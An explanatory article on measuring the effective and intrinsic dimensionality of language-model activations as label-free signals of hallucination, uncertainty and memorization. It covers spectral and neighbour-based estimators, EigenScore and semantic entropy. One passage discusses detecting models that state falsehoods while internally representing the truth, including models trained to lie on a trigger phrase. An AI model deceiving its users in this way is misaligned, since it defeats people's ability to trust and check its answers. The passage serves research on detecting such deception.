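# Effective dimensionality of activations as a label-free diagnostic of model internal states

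## Hidden states and the idea of counting their dimensions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. The effective dimensionality of a set of activations is the number of independent directions along which those lists vary, and it is usually far smaller than the number of entries in each list. Researchers, working mostly with large language models, have proposed it as a diagnostic. It might rise when a language model is uncertain of an answer, or when its output conflicts with information it holds, and fall when a generative model reproduces its training data. Computing it does not require examples labeled true or false.

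### From tokens to hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design, the transformer, converts each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks, also called layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Some models have 12 blocks, and others have 96 or more. Within each block, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward component then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token keeps a single running vector throughout the stack. After the last block, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

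A hidden state is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. All hidden states in a model have the same length, which is 512 numbers in the original transformer and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a model used in many of the experiments. The vector depends on the token's context. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A model that reads from left to right processes "it" before reaching the last word, so the hidden state at that point might carry aspects of both readings. In such a model, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text, which is why many methods use only that one.

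A text of 100 tokens, run through 32 layers of width 4,096, produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. To compute a diagnostic from them, a researcher picks a set of hidden states, usually from one layer, and stacks them as the rows of a table called the activation matrix. Ten hidden states from Llama-2-7B make a matrix of 10 rows and 4,096 columns, and each row is a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

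### Why 4,096 coordinates may hold only a few directions

Suppose an engineer puts 4,096 thermometers in an office building and reads them once an hour. Each hour's readings form one point in a space with 4,096 coordinates. If only the outdoor temperature and the boiler setting matter, those two numbers determine every reading, and a year of points lies on a two-dimensional sheet in that space. Real thermometers have small errors that push the points slightly off the sheet in all directions, so counting every direction in which the points vary would give a number in the thousands. Useful measures therefore weight each direction by how far the points spread along it, or use only the positions of points relative to their neighbours.

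The sheet may also bend. If the radiators cut out above a certain temperature, the readings no longer change in proportion to the two causes, and the sheet curves through many flat directions of the surrounding space. Measures such as effective rank count these directions, whereas the intrinsic dimension is still two, because two numbers locate any point on the sheet.

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe the same thing in terms of constraints on the data. Each independent constraint removes one direction in which a point can move and still look like the rest of the data, so d coordinates with ℓ such constraints leave d − ℓ directions. For instance, requiring a picture to show a face rules out nearly all random changes to its pixels, leaving changes of expression, lighting, hair and so on.

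The hidden states of trained language models seem to have far fewer underlying dimensions than coordinates. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) describes intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of variables that captures the essential structure of the data, and notes that hidden states for a given task often lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that across six models whose hidden states have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22, or 1 to 3 percent of the number of coordinates, and did not grow with that number.

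Intrinsic dimension also depends on the layer. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that it rises through the shallow layers, peaks in the middle-to-deep part of the network and declines gradually towards the output, a profile already visible early in training. Values from layers 5 and 20 are therefore not comparable, even for the same text. The absolute numbers also call for some caution. All three works use the same estimator, which relies only on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so their results agree partly because they share a method. Their estimates also describe whole clouds of hidden states, whereas a diagnostic has to give a number for a single question or answer.

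### Three activation matrices

What that number means depends on what the rows are.

One way to build the matrix is to use one row per sampled answer. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, had a model answer each question ten times and kept one hidden state per answer, taken at the last token in the middle layer. When the answers share a meaning, the ten vectors are highly correlated and most of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix (the amounts of variation along its separate directions) are close to zero. More of the eigenvalues are sizeable when the answers diverge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, build a similar matrix and interpret its effective rank as the effective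 number of semantic categories among the answers. Ten rows can span at most ten directions, so this score ranges from 1 to 10 regardless of the model's width. It measures how much the model's answers to one question differ, and it requires generating ten answers instead of one.

Another kind of matrix has one row per token from a single forward pass, which is one run of a text through the network. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) uses an m × d matrix of this kind, for m tokens and hidden states of length d. The text need not come from the model under study. Yeats and colleagues composed questions and answers from templates, ran them through Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the hidden states. The effective dimensionality of the matrix describes how varied the hidden states are within that text. A longer text adds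 rows, so the hidden states can spread over more dimensions whatever the text is about.

The remaining construction has one row for each of many inputs. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, generated answers to 2,000 questions from each of several datasets and took the last-token hidden state for each answer. They estimated the dimension around each of these points from the distances to its 500 nearest neighbours. Each answer gets its own estimate, called the local intrinsic dimension, but the estimate depends on the other stored points, the reference set, and can change if a different set is used.

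The same formula is often applied to different sets of vectors, so it is easy to overlook that the results mean different things. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies one entropy formula to the tokens within a prompt, and again to a matrix that holds one averaged vector for each of many prompts. A low value for the tokens means that the hidden states within a text are redundant, while a low value for the averages means that the network barely separates one text from another.

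If a model gives the same forty-token answer ten times, the matrix of sampled answers has ten identical rows and a dimension of one. The token matrix of any single answer has forty different rows and may have a much higher dimension. Both values are correct because they describe different matrices, so the claim that false answers "have higher dimension" means little unless the rows are specified.

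### Hallucinations, probes and AUROC

The usual test case is hallucination. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as fluent output that conflicts with established facts or lacks support in the context the model received. An output can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Somebody who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, even though it is correct about the real world.

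In experiments, researchers use a rule of thumb to decide which answers count as hallucinations. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer reaches a fixed threshold, and as a hallucination otherwise. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets, have another language model judge each response and leave out cases where the model declined to answer. Both methods label error, not uncertainty. Liang and colleagues point out that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers have to check an uncertainty score against something that does, most often correctness. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time with no sign of doubt, and no measure of uncertainty would catch that error.

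A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states. The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights until p is high on examples marked as hallucinated and low on the others. In effect, training picks out one direction in the space of hidden states. A label-free method instead computes a score from the activations with a fixed formula, so it needs no examples marked as true or false, honest or deceptive, normal or abnormal. Testing whether the score works still requires labels.

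The standard metric for both is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (here a hallucination) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three hallucinated answers score 9, 7 and 4, and two correct answers score 5 and 2, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucination has the higher score in five of them, all except the 4 against the 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

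AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it, so it can be used to compare measures on very different scales. However, it doesn't show where to set the threshold for flagging a hallucination. It also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, so where they are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

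### Why do without labels?

One reason to avoid labels is their cost. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) estimates that annotating the question-answering part of the RAGTruth dataset cost roughly $3,000, with two annotators at $25 an hour marking the hallucinated passages in each response. The paper's own dataset, PsiloQA, used GPT-4o as the annotator and cost $535 for some 70,000 examples, or less than a cent each. Cost alone is therefore a weaker argument for avoiding labels than it used to be.

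But GPT-4o had a reference passage to compare each answer with. Without one, a person or a system has to find the facts. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search for this and describe their procedure as expensive. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 84 percent of 50 cases. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught about 81 percent of them but also flagged about 16 percent of the unchanged items. The labels were reusable, in that annotated responses from one model could be used to train effective probes for others.

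The better argument for a label-free signal is that cases where a model holds knowledge it does not report may be hard to label reliably. Alignment researchers call the task of getting at this knowledge Eliciting Latent Knowledge, and its hardest case is a model that gives a false answer while representing the true one internally. Checking the answer against the facts shows that it is wrong, but not whether the model was mistaken or deceptive, and a probe for deception would need examples of each. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to lie whenever a trigger phrase appears may only be showing a conditioned reflex, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model takes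 to be true, in which case its "lie" is better described as an honest answer.

### What the dimension is supposed to do

Wang and colleagues expect dimension to rise with uncertainty. They reason that generation always involves some randomness, but that hidden states stay on much the same course despite it when the model has solid knowledge. When that knowledge is missing, small random differences early on can push the hidden states apart in meaning, so the sampled answers spread across more directions. Yin and colleagues also expect false answers to have higher dimension, but for a different reason. They suggest that truthful text is closer to ordinary human language and so more structured, whereas a hallucinated continuation mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own and should therefore lie on a more complicated surface.

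*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) proposes the conflict hypothesis, which holds that a model that states a falsehood while encoding the truth internally should have more competing structure in its hidden states than a model that is simply wrong. Its token states from a single forward pass should therefore be harder to compress into a few main directions, even when both models produce the same wrong words.

Memorization should instead lower the local intrinsic dimension. Ross and colleagues study this quantity in image generators, where the points are images rather than hidden states. They propose that a model has memorized a training image when the surface it has learned has too few dimensions at that image. In the extreme case, the dimension there is zero and the model can only return an exact copy. In milder cases, the layout is fixed but a colour or texture can still vary, so the surface has a few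 dimensions there, but far fewer than at a comparable image the model has not memorized.

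## How rank and intrinsic dimension are computed

Linear measures of dimension use the spectrum of the activation matrix, and neighbour-based estimators use the distances between hidden states.

### Measures computed from the spectrum

The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states and a non-negative singular value for each. The singular value measures how far the rows extend in total along its direction. If the rows have a mean of zero, the squared singular value divided by the number of rows is the variance along that direction, which is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Dividing by the number of rows scales every eigenvalue equally, so the example below omits this step, and singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1 give eigenvalues of 9, 4, 1 and 1.

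The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, which is 4 here. It has the same weakness as counting every direction in the thermometer example, because ten differently worded answers will nearly always have rank ten, however similar their meanings. Del Giudice (2020) instead describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Effective dimensionality need not be a whole number.

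The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

In the example, the participation ratio is (9 + 4 + 1 + 1)² / (81 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 225/99, or 2.27. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the exact rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 20, the 20 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 percent of the variance.

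Effective rank uses entropy instead. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), divide each singular value sᵢ by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ / Σsⱼ

Entropy is zero when one direction has the entire share and ln n when n directions have equal shares, so taking the exponential gives the number of directions, 1 or n. In the example, the shares are 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Their entropy is 1.277, so the effective rank is exp(1.277) ≈ 3.59.

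Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that rotating the matrix or multiplying it by a constant does not change the effective rank. They illustrate the difference from exact rank with a 4 × 4 covariance matrix in which a parameter ρ sets the correlation between neighbouring variables. The exact rank is 4 for any ρ below 1. By their formula, the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

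Many papers apply the same formula to eigenvalues instead of singular values. The shares in the example then become 9/15, 4/15, 1/15 and 1/15, and the effective rank drops to 2.77, because squaring makes the large values more dominant. Both numbers are effective ranks in Roy and Vetterli's sense, one of the activation matrix and the other of its covariance matrix, but the two kinds of value are not comparable. A result from Roy and Vetterli gives some reason to prefer the eigenvalue version. They consider many independent random vectors with a given covariance matrix. As the number of vectors grows, the number of coefficients per vector needed for an accurate joint description approaches the exponential of the entropy of that matrix's eigenvalues.

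Residual rank is the share of the summed singular values that lies outside the k largest. With k = 2, the example gives (1 + 1)/7, or about 0.29. The result is a proportion rather than a count, and it depends on the researcher's choice of k.

The log-determinant score is the mean logarithm of the eigenvalues:

log-determinant score = (1/n) Σ ln λᵢ

The log-determinant score is the mean of the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 9, 4, 1 and 1, it is (ln 9 + ln 4 + ln 1 + ln 1)/4 = 0.90. The name comes from the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues and grows with the volume the points fill. A single zero eigenvalue would make the score minus infinity, so researchers first add a small constant to every eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues use 0.001 when they compute EigenScore, a log-determinant score for sampled answers.

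The table shows how the measures respond to doubling all the activations, stretching the largest direction tenfold, or removing the smallest direction.

| Measure | 3, 2, 1, 1 | All doubled: 6, 4, 2, 2 | Largest × 10: 30, 2, 1, 1 | Smallest removed: 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 3.59 | 3.59 | 1.62 | 2.75 |
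| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1.05 | 2.29 |
| Residual rank, k = 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Log-determinant score (0.001 added) | 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.05 | −0.83 |

Doubling the activations leaves their arrangement and participation ratio unchanged, but it multiplies every eigenvalue by four, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-determinant score. If the activations are stretched far along one direction, they lie close to a line, so the participation ratio falls almost to 1, but they also fill more volume, so the log-determinant score rises. Two papers could therefore study the same hidden states and report opposite changes in "dimension" because one used a rank and the other a volume.

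The last column shows how much the log-determinant score depends on the smallest eigenvalues. Most of the drop from 0.90 to −0.83 comes from the logarithm of the added constant, so a different constant would give a different score.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring subtracts the mean hidden state from every row of the activation matrix before the decomposition. Without it, the mean's offset from the origin counts as a direction of variation.

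The four hidden states (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) show how centring affects these measures. They differ only in the last two coordinates. Before centring, the eigenvalues are 400, 2 and 2, and the participation ratio is 1.02, since nearly all of the total comes from the 10 that the four states share. After centring, the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 0, and the participation ratio is 2. Effective rank computed from singular values rises from 1.58 to 2. Centring can also lower these measures, because n centred rows have a rank of at most n − 1. Ten sampled answers can therefore span ten dimensions before centring but at most nine after it.

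Wang and colleagues' procedure computes the singular values directly from the hidden states without centring them, whereas a covariance matrix includes centring by definition. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each coordinate's mean over the inputs, as in the example, from subtracting each input's mean over its own coordinates. The two operations generally give different dimensions.

### Too few rows and noisy rows

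An activation matrix usually holds a small sample of the hidden states that a model could produce, and a small sample makes the dimension look too low. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. If γ is the true value, P the number of rows and Q the number of coordinates, the measured value satisfies, on average:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The rule assumes that P, Q and γ are all large and that the rows have similar lengths. For a true dimension of 50 and 4,096 coordinates, it predicts a measured value of about 33 with 100 rows and 47 with 1,000. If two sets of hidden states have the same true dimension, the one with more rows will therefore have a higher measured value. This is one way sequence length affects a measure computed over tokens.

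Chun and colleagues also propose a correction for the bias. The participation ratio is a ratio of two averages over products of activations, and the bias comes from products that use the same row where they should use different ones. Their estimator leaves those products out. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last-token hidden state of each sentence. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected measure was much too low, although its profile across layers kept the same overall shape.

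Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses this effect for rows that are averages over several contexts. The remaining sampling noise spreads about equally over all coordinates, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and noise adds 0.01 to the variance in each of 4,096 directions, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 245. In that paper, the variance behind the noise differed by a factor of 700 between random seeds, so the offset could not have been the same for every seed. Its solution is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the participation ratio from the covariance between them, because independent noise does not correlate across the halves.

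### A coiled curve

None of these corrections helps when the hidden states lie on a curve. For example, points scattered along a spring made of thin wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any of them. But if the spring has many turns and is about a fifth taller than it is wide, the points vary about equally in all three directions. The three eigenvalues are then nearly the same, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both close to three.

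A small ball around any point on the wire contains only a short, nearly straight piece of it. If the radius of the ball doubles, the number of points inside doubles too. On a flat sheet the number would go up fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. In general, if N₁ points lie within radius r₁ and N₂ within radius r₂, the dimension is approximately:

ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

Once the ball is large enough to reach the next turn of the spring, the count grows faster and the estimate rises above one. The estimated dimension therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured.

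Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give the exact definition of local intrinsic dimension in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the point of interest. The local intrinsic dimension is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this expression equals m.

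### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

With a finite sample, the radius cannot shrink to zero, so researchers use the nearest neighbours available. The most common method comes from Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. As *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) sets out the derivation, it assumes that the points have constant density within a small ball and that the surface is flat there. The number of points within radius r can then be treated as a random process whose rate grows as r to the power d − 1, where d is the unknown dimension. The estimate is the d that makes the observed distances most probable. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, it is:

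d = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ) ], with i from 1 to k − 1

Ma and colleagues use nearly the same formula for the local intrinsic dimension, but average over all k terms, including the last one, which is ln 1 = 0:

LID = −1 / mean(ln(rᵢ/rₖ))

Suppose a hidden state has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, and the mean is −0.592. The LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the neighbours are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 instead, the mean logarithm is −0.118 and the LID is about 8.5. Averaging over k − 1 terms instead of k would give 1.3 and 6.3, but the difference is negligible with several hundred neighbours.

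The furthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, so the estimate depends on how the neighbours are spread within that distance. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface. At dimension 1.7, about 61 percent of the volume lies within three quarters of the radius, but at dimension 8.5 less than 9 percent does. Neighbours at almost equal distances are therefore a sign of high dimension. Like the participation ratio, the LID does not depend on overall scale, so multiplying all the distances by ten leaves it unchanged.

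A researcher averages the local estimates to get a single estimate for a whole cloud of hidden states. The ordinary mean of 1.7 and 8.5 is 5.1. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) describes a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani, who average the inverses of the local estimates and then invert the result, because ordinary averaging gives values that are too high when k is small. This lowers the combined estimate in the example to 2.8.

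TwoNN, the estimator behind the values in the previous section, uses only the ratio μ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. Under the same assumption of constant local density, the share of points with a ratio below μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* calculates d directly as n / Σ ln μᵢ, where n is the number of points. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* instead plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, discards the largest tenth of the ratios and takes the slope of a line through the origin. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.035 in twenty, so at realistic dimensions the estimate depends on differences of a few percent between two distances, which noise easily disturbs. In a simulation with added noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN gave values far above the true local dimension.

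GRIDE is a generalization that compares more distant neighbours, usually the k-th with the (k/2)-th, such as the 128th with the 64th. It can therefore measure dimension at several scales.

Correlation dimension is an older measure from the study of chaotic systems. Let C(ε) be the fraction of all pairs of points that are closer together than ε. If C(ε) grows as ε to the power D, then D is the correlation dimension, which is the slope of the straight part of a plot of ln C(ε) against ln ε. For example, if halving ε leaves a quarter as many close pairs, D is 2. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) apply this method to the sequence of hidden states that a small reasoning model produces as it writes, and report non-integer, fractal structure that is most pronounced in the last layers. The method gives one value for the whole set of points rather than a separate value for each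 point.

### The choice of k

A small k keeps the neighbourhood local but makes the estimate noisy. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) cites a variance of approximately d²/(k − 3) for Levina and Bickel's estimator. For a true dimension of 20, the standard deviation is almost 5 at k = 20 and about 0.9 at k = 500. Small differences between individual answers therefore mean little when each LID is computed from a single hidden state at k = 20. Ma and colleagues could still distinguish manipulated images from normal ones with k = 20 and batches of only 100 images, because the gap between the two groups was large.

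A large k also causes errors, because the ball then extends over regions where the surface bends, the density changes or the data end, and the formula's assumptions no longer hold. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that in some methods the number of neighbours limits how high the estimate can be. One of them cannot return much more than log₂ k, or about 4.3 for k = 20, whatever the data.

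These estimators also become less accurate in high dimensions, whatever the value of k. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran TwoNN and Levina and Bickel's method on surfaces of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, by a margin that grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Researchers therefore often treat the estimate as a lower bound.

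Changing k can reverse a comparison. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B's last-token hidden states for passages ending in a noun or a preposition. With 10,000 samples of each and k = 128, nouns had the higher dimension in almost every layer. But the nouns included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

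To find out why, they built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, with the number of different final nouns ranging from one to 10,000 across the datasets. Hidden states for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If each word has more than k passages, a passage's k nearest neighbours can all end in the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's hidden state varies with context. If each word has k/2 passages or fewer, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares have to end in other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary as a whole. For N passages, the change begins when the number of different words reaches N/k, which is about 78 for 10,000 passages and k = 128. With no fitted parameters, this rule predicted the transition at all six values of k. Adding different words lowered the estimate before the transition and raised it afterwards.

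Clustering by word also explains the original comparison. Each noun had about four passages on average and each preposition about 230, so at k = 128 the noun estimate mostly compared different words, while the preposition estimate mostly compared contexts of the same word. An estimate of intrinsic dimension should therefore be reported with k, the sample size and the make-up of the sample. The clustering weakens with depth. In the last layers, for the most varied datasets, only 20 to 40 percent of the nearest neighbours shared the word, compared with nearly all in early and middle layers.

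### Ordinary values and depth profiles

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) provides the largest set of baseline values. It tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions, using the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The intrinsic dimensions range from 5 to 38 in spaces of 768 to 4,096 coordinates. A value of 25 is therefore unremarkable in itself, and a diagnostic has to measure how far a value departs from what is normal for a given model, layer and type of input.

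Joshi and colleagues also found the rise and fall across layers described in the previous section. It was clearest in the output of the feedforward components, while the running hidden state changed more gradually. In most models, the peak was close to the layer at which the model first settled on an answer. They identified that layer by converting intermediate states into token probabilities. Larger models tended to peak earlier and end at a lower dimension.

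The hump also appears with ordinary text. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words in five separate batches, and found a peak in the middle layers of every model. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had another peak near the final layer. A high value in a late layer may therefore be normal for one model family and unusual for another.

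Linear measures show a similar pattern. Chun and colleagues' participation ratios in Llama 3 rise towards the middle layers and then fall. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) counts the linear directions needed to reconstruct the activations in the feedforward components. The middle layers needed the most directions in nearly all the models, though OLMo-2-7B was an exception at one of the measurement sites. The profile across layers hardly depended on the text, with correlations of 0.94 or more between a Chinese corpus and five English ones. However, Chinese text needed about 6 percentage points more of the available directions.

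Two studies of reasoning found shapes other than the hump. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dimension falls in the middle layers of Qwen3 while the model solves school mathematics problems. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rapid decline with depth, often to fewer than ten dimensions. These results do not necessarily contradict the hump, because the rows are different. Both studies recorded one hidden state for each step of a text the model was writing, whereas the others recorded one for each of many unrelated texts. Successive steps of the same solution share most of their context. A study that follows one answer as the model writes it therefore needs a separate baseline, since the hump describes last-token states over many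 inputs.

### Does the estimate track the real dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising part of the hump cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. If two numbers determine every reading in a building, they also determine anything computed from those readings. Schulte and Rügamer prove that intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Jaca and colleagues note that attention does not meet this condition for unbounded inputs, but the inputs are bounded when the vocabulary and the length of the text are finite.

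A language model's finite vocabulary allows only a finite number of texts of a given length, so the activations for those texts form a finite set of points in each layer. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so the strict intrinsic dimension is zero in every layer. Estimates of 5 to 38 describe how the points are arranged at scales comparable to the distances between them.

Schulte and Rügamer used 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in three models to investigate what drives the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. For example, adding 10 to distances of 1 and 2 gives 11 and 12, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.09. All these estimators give a high dimension when the ratio is near 1. The entropy of the eigenvalues, from which the effective rank is computed, rose and fell with the estimates. The average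 angle between hidden states hardly changed, and the number of coordinates could not be responsible because it was 4,096 throughout. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how variance spreads over linear directions.

The evidence for that last step is a resemblance between curves, but a measure of spread over the whole cloud can differ greatly from one computed around a single point, as the coiled spring shows. Still, the theorem is a good reason to interpret a change in dimension between layers as a change in how the hidden states are arranged, without assuming that the network has added independent variables. Most diagnostics use dimension to compare two sets of inputs at the same layer. The theorem does not directly rule out these comparisons, but they have the same problems with bias and scale.

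### A different quantity with the same name

In research on training, "intrinsic dimension" refers instead to a number of parameters. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a chosen accuracy on a task. They keep the original weights fixed, train small added matrices of various sizes, and record the smallest size that reaches that accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on school mathematics, this number ranged from about 1.5 million when the training solutions were program code to 5.2 billion when they were bare answers. The numbers depend on the task, the training data and the chosen accuracy, and computing them requires repeated training. The numbers measure how hard a task is to learn and have no direct relation to the number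 of dimensions that hidden states occupy when a trained model processes text.

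## Variation across sampled answers as a sign of uncertainty

A language model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asking the same question several times can expose a confabulation if there is a way to measure how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy measures this from the text of the answers, while EigenScore and effective rank use their hidden states.

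### EigenScore

Chen and colleagues introduced EigenScore, which uses ten hidden states, one for each sampled answer. They subtract from each hidden state the mean of its own coordinates, then take the dot product of each pair of the resulting vectors. This gives a 10 × 10 matrix C of how closely the answers agree. EigenScore is the log-determinant score of C, which is the mean logarithm of its eigenvalues after adding α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry.

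Chen's group calls C a covariance matrix, but this procedure does not subtract the mean over the answers. Ten identical answers therefore give C one large eigenvalue, whereas subtracting that mean would leave none.

The paper interprets the score as differential entropy, which extends Shannon entropy to continuous quantities. If hidden states follow a normal distribution, their differential entropy is half the sum of the log eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, plus a constant. A higher score would mean that the model's answers are more spread out in the space of meanings. This interpretation is better taken as an analogy, because ten answers leave almost all of the 4,096 directions without any variation, so the true formula would give minus infinity. A few clusters of repeated answers are also nothing like a normal distribution.

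The constant α has a large effect on the score. When asked what to call a good that can replace another, LLaMA-7B answered either "substitute" or "a substitute" every time. The eigenvalues were 5.11, 0.18 and eight equal to α, which was 0.001. The printed scores match base-10 logarithms, so each of those eight contributes −3, and the score is −2.40. Ten identical answers score about −2.63. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave seven different wordings, including "in the liver" and "fatty tissues". Seven eigenvalues were above α, and the score rose to −1.40. In these examples, the score depends mostly on how many answers repeat an earlier one word for word.

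EigenScore worked well in the original tests. On LLaMA-7B, its AUROC was 0.80 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.82 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Average word overlap between the sampled answers scored 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity (a score based on the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer) did slightly better than EigenScore, at 0.84 against 0.83. EigenScore worked much better with hidden states from the middle layers than from the first or last ones, and better with the last token's hidden state than with an average over all tokens.

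### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures uncertainty without needing hidden states. It samples about ten answers and clusters them by meaning. A second language model is used to check whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up in one cluster. The score is the Shannon entropy of the clusters' probabilities. The standard version calculates these from the token probabilities of the answers, and a discrete version uses the number of answers in each cluster.

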